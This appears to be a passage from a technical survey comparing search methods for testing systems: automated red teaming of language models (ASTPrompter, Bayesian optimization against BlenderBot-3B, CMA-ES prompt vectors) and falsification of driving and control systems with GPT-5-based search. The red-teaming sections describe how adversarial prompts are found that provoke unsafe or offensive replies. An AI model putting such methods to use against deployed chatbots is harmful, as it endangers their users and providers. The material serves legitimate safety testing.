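ASTPrompter produced unsafe replies about five times as often as the best alternative. Its prompts have a log-perplexity 0.6 higher per token than ordinary text from the model, which Hardy and colleagues describe as almost no change. Over 20 tokens, this difference adds up to 12, which makes a typical ASTPrompter prompt about 160,000 times less likely than a typical prompt from the untrained model. These prompts are still far more natural than GCG strings. In Moss's tests, the average log-perplexity was 14.3 for GCG strings and 12.9 for Kov strings, although Moss measured it with a different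 model.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the comparison uses one random seed and the same classifier for training and measurement. When Llama attacked Llama in the main comparison, the replies had an average probability of 0.43 of being unsafe, but in separate transfer tests the average was 0.23. The targets also had no safety tuning, so the rates don't apply to finished chatbots.

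In the transfer tests, the attacker mattered far more than the target. The attacker trained from Mistral 7B got average unsafe probabilities of 0.66 to 0.76 on all four targets, while the one trained from TinyLlama never got above 0.07. A model without chat training continues whatever text it receives, so an attacker that steers the conversation towards an unpleasant subject may succeed with almost any such target.

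The reward was easy to apply to text because it needs only a probability for each input and a score for each result. A language model provides the probability directly, whereas a driving engineer has to build a model of how pedestrians move or sensors fail to get it.

### Bayesian optimization with a borrowed distance

A Gaussian process requires a measure of how similar two inputs are. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a pretrained language model to turn each prompt into a sentence embedding. The Gaussian process then compares these embeddings, with a separate length scale for each embedding dimension.

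An optimizer could find the most promising point in the embedding space, but there may be no sentence at that point. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a fixed pool of 63,000 to a million sentences, taken from dialogue collections or generated by a language model. The Gaussian process scores these sentences, and the search sends the most promising ones to the target.

A second version also edits the sentences by replacing words with ones suggested by a masked language model, which fills gaps in text. It uses one Gaussian process to predict how bad a reply each sentence's best edit could provoke, then another to choose among the edits.

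The goal of red teaming is to find many varied failures, so expected improvement has to be modified. The standard version compares each candidate with the best score so far, so after one extremely offensive reply, milder failures would no longer count. The red-teaming version caps the reference score at the threshold for failure, so milder failures still count. It also subtracts a penalty for wording that resembles earlier failures.

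With a budget of 20,000 queries, the editing version found more than three times as many failures in the chatbot BlenderBot-3B as the baselines did, and the failures were more varied. Without edits, 20,000 queries could cover only 2% of the pool's million sentences. To limit computation, the search fits the Gaussian process to a well-spread subset of past trials and chooses new trials in batches.

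This result supports the prediction that Bayesian optimization can work on text if it compares texts by meaning. It also goes somewhat further, because the prediction assumed that each trial takes a lot of time or compute, and 20,000 trials is a lot for this method. But it doesn't show that a Gaussian process is the best way to learn from the scores, since a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings might do as well. Part of the problem was also easy to learn, because BlenderBot tended to reply offensively to offensive messages. The correlation between the offensiveness scores of the message and the reply was 0.24 to 0.46, depending on the pool, and the method can use the message's score as an additional input.

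More recent papers represent text in other ways. *Chatter Attack* (2026), which searches for prompts that make a model waste computation, represents a prompt by the embeddings of its individual tokens. Tokens with related meanings are then close together, but moving a phrase by one position may change the prompt's representation considerably. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) applies Bayesian optimization to system prompts and changes how they are represented during the search. The other half of the prediction, that comparing raw tokens position by position would hardly beat random search, is still untested.

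### CMA-ES on prompt vectors

CMA-ES can search a language model's input embeddings instead of its tokens. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (2022) did this to improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks. The method places vectors of freely chosen numbers in front of the input, where the embeddings of a written prompt would go. With 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, the search has 51,200 parameters, and CMA-ES's full covariance matrix would have about 1.3 billion distinct entries. The method therefore restricts the search to a random subspace with a few hundred dimensions.

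Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, tested whether restricting the search to a subspace helps. They shortened the prompt to five vectors, or 5,120 numbers, so that CMA-ES could also run in the full space. With 10,000 evaluations each, the full search reached a lower training loss than the search in a 500-dimensional subspace on all seven tasks. The loss was 0.007 rather than 0.031 on one task, and 0.248 rather than 0.274 on the hardest.

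This progress is surprising because, by Hansen's formula, 10,000 trials are far too few for CMA-ES to learn the shape of its sampling distribution when it searches over 5,120 parameters. The search must have improved mainly by moving the mean and adjusting the step size.

The replacement Cai and colleagues propose fits this explanation. It drops the covariance matrix and adjusts the step size as if the problem had 500 dimensions instead of 51,200, which makes the adjustment about ten times faster. The population-based version of this search matched the subspace method's training loss on most tasks. It did worse on new examples until the researchers added a loss term that discourages overfitting.

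They chose 500 dimensions to match the earlier method's subspace, but they estimated that about 250 matter. They based this estimate on how the loss gradients at 5,000 random prompts spread out, and it hardly grew with prompt length. So text may have fewer important directions than the 20 token positions suggest. But these directions seem to change from one part of the space to another, and a fixed random subspace misses them.

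These results don't make CMA-ES a useful attack on a chatbot. The vectors don't correspond to any text, so nobody can type them, and an ordinary commercial interface wouldn't accept them. Turning them into tokens would require the rounding that ruined the results of PEZ and GBDA. The experiments do show that CMA-ES can search a language model's continuous inputs, and that the difficulty is only in converting the results back to tokens. The prediction was also that CMA-ES would do better on a few numbers that control how a model writes. The subspace result doesn't support that, but a random subspace is a poor substitute for a few meaningful controls.

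### Gradients through a driving simulator

Suppose the search sets the sideways acceleration of the driver who changes lane in 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. An extra 1 m/s² in the first step moves the car about 50 cm further sideways by the end, while the same change in the last step moves it 0.5 cm. One backward pass through the equations of motion gives all 50 effects, whereas estimating them by changing one acceleration at a time takes 51 simulations.

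KING, a 2022 method for the CARLA simulator, takes its gradients from a simple model of vehicle motion, so CARLA doesn't have to be differentiable. Like GCG, it uses an approximate gradient to choose changes and a real trial to check whether they help.

But the equations of motion alone don't include how the system under test reacts. If the ego vehicle brakes as soon as the other car drifts towards it, a change that seems to bring the cars closer may leave them further apart. A gradient through the whole loop would include the braking, but only if the driving software is also differentiable, and it would still miss sudden switches between driving modes. The saving predicted for hundreds of parameters follows from the arithmetic, but the actual saving depends on the system under test.

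### GPT-5 as a search method for control systems

GLLMPro, an entrant in the 2026 falsification competition, replaces the numerical optimizer with GPT-5. In each round, GPT-5 reads the requirement, a description of the system's inputs and the robustness of earlier trials, then proposes up to eight new inputs as lists of numbers. A program discards proposals that break the input limits or repeat an earlier trial, and these don't count towards the budget.

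The table compares GLLMPro with random search, using Khandait and colleagues' results for the fixed input format. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations.

| Requirement | Random search | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 | 0 | 10; 1 |
| AT2: engine speed stays below 4,750 | 10; 18.8 | 10; 1 |
| AT54: fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds | 10; 47.9 | 10; 161 |
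| AT6a: limited road speed at low engine speed | 10; 156.6 | 10; 30.7 |
| AT6abc: AT6a and two similar limits together | 10; 149.0 | 10; 350.8 |
| CC2: last gap regularly reaches 15 | 10; 12.4 | 10; 1.1 |
| CC5: a timed rule about the first and last gaps | 10; 37.4 | 7; 250.9 |
| PM: a pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in ten seconds | 6; 575.8 | 10; 4.8 |

GLLMPro did best when the requirement suggests how to violate it. For example, a driver breaks a speed limit by pressing the throttle and staying off the brake, and GPT-5 chose that combination on the first simulation in all ten runs.

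It did much worse than random search on AT54, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. To violate AT54, the car has to shift into fourth gear and then leave it too soon, which depends on timing. The robustness score also gives little guidance, because gears take whole numbers and the score stays the same across many different inputs. A flat score was one of the conditions expected to favour random trials.

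GPT-5 showed another weakness on AT6abc, where it needed about 11 times as many simulations as on AT6a. AT6abc combines AT6a with two other requirements, so any input that violates AT6a also violates AT6abc. GPT-5 could have ignored the other two requirements and repeated what worked for AT6a. The team had set GPT-5 to low reasoning effort, which may be part of the reason it didn't.

GLLMPro has no results for CC4 or CCx, two of the requirements that were hardest for random search, so its overall record may look better than it would with a complete set of results.

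### Search, reasoning or memory

The gearbox benchmark has been public since 2015, and GLLMPro's prompts kept its original signal names. GPT-5 could have searched for the answer to AT1, worked it out from the meaning of "throttle", or remembered it from a paper.

The competition's five SB problems could help to rule out memory as an explanation. A program generated them by training models on artificial input and output traces. Their outputs have names such as b1 and b2, so a language model can't use knowledge of cars to solve them, and there is much less published material for it to remember. However, GLLMPro apparently has no published results on these problems.

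Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran the best available test. They built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and varied the information in its prompt. The barest version gives the model only numbered inputs and the robustness of past trials. The next adds the signal names and the requirement. The full version also shows how the outputs developed in each trial and which moment determined the robustness. The table gives results for GPT-5-nano, a small model, with at most 100 simulations per run and a freer input format than GLLMPro's.

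| Requirement | Numbers only | With names and requirement | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9; 25.2 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.2 |
| AT6b: like AT6a, over a longer period | 5; 60.2 | 9; 50.7 | 10; 9.3 |
| CC5 | 10; 12.0 | 5; 59.0 | 7; 29.0 |
| NNx: position of a levitating magnet | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |
| AT54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success on the first simulation needn't involve memory or reasoning about the requirement. On NNx, the model succeeded immediately without seeing the requirement or any names, although random search failed in all ten runs. Presumably a simple guess, such as giving every input the same value, is enough. Random search almost never makes such a guess because it draws each number separately.

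Something similar may explain much of the result on AT1 without names. The violation is at a corner of the input space, with the throttle at its maximum and the brake at zero. Only six of the ten numbers affect the first 20 seconds, so a search that randomly set each number to its minimum or maximum would need at most about 64 simulations on average. GPT-5-nano used 36 per success, counting its failed run, which is a much smaller advantage than it had over ordinary random search.

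With names and the requirement, the average on AT1 fell to 1.4. The drop could come from reasoning or memory, but reasoning is enough to explain it, since anyone who knows what a throttle does would try the same input. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found the same argument in the reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on AT1. They caution that this is not direct evidence about the GPT-5 models, whose full reasoning they couldn't see.

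On CC5, the names and the requirement made the search worse. If the model had memorised the solution, recognising the problem should have helped it. More likely, the complicated requirement led it to a wrong idea that it kept pursuing. GLLMPro, which used a stronger model, also did worse than random search on CC5.

The clearest sign of actual search is in AT6b, where names helped only a little but information about earlier trials cut the average number of simulations from 50.7 to 9.3. The model was using its measurements to correct the next attempt.

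The zeros for AT54 are only weak evidence of poor performance. In this input format, random search found a violation in only three of ten runs, even with 1,500 simulations each. At that rate, random search would have an 80% chance of finding nothing in the 1,000 simulations that GPT-5-nano used.

A cleaner test for memory would keep the familiar names but change the simulated car so that the published solutions no longer worked. The model should keep proposing those solutions if it is recalling them, and should adapt if it is using the measurements.

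### The cost of a proposal

With GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort, LLM-Falsifier found a violation of AT2 on the first simulation in every run, but one round on the gearbox model took 82 seconds on average. Random search needs 7.6 simulations for AT2 in the same input format, so it finishes first unless a simulation takes more than about 12 seconds. GPT-5-nano also succeeded on the first simulation and took 11 seconds per round, so the smaller model is the better choice for easy requirements.

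The larger model was worth its cost on hard requirements. It found a violation of CC4 in five of ten runs, after 59 simulations on average, while random search and GPT-5-nano with the full prompt never found one.

### Language models that write driving scenarios

Language models already write many test scenarios for automated driving. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, they typically work with high-level descriptions and receive only a pass or fail result. A model can specify that a van cuts in and brakes just before a motorway exit, but that result doesn't show whether a shorter gap would have brought the cars closer to a collision.

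Language models were predicted to be good at such broad choices and poor at choosing between gaps of 19 m and 20 m. The results on control systems fit the first half of this prediction, since the models did best where they could infer the right kind of input from its meaning. The second half was too pessimistic, because on AT6b and CC4 the models found suitable numbers when the score was graded and they could see what had happened in earlier trials.

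Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest using a language model to explore and a numerical optimizer to refine. For the cut-in, the model could propose the manoeuvre and ten sets of speeds and gaps. Bayesian optimization could use those ten trials as part of its initial sample and then adjust the numbers without further calls to the language model. The rest of the initial sample should be random, because the language model's proposals were worse than chance on CC5.
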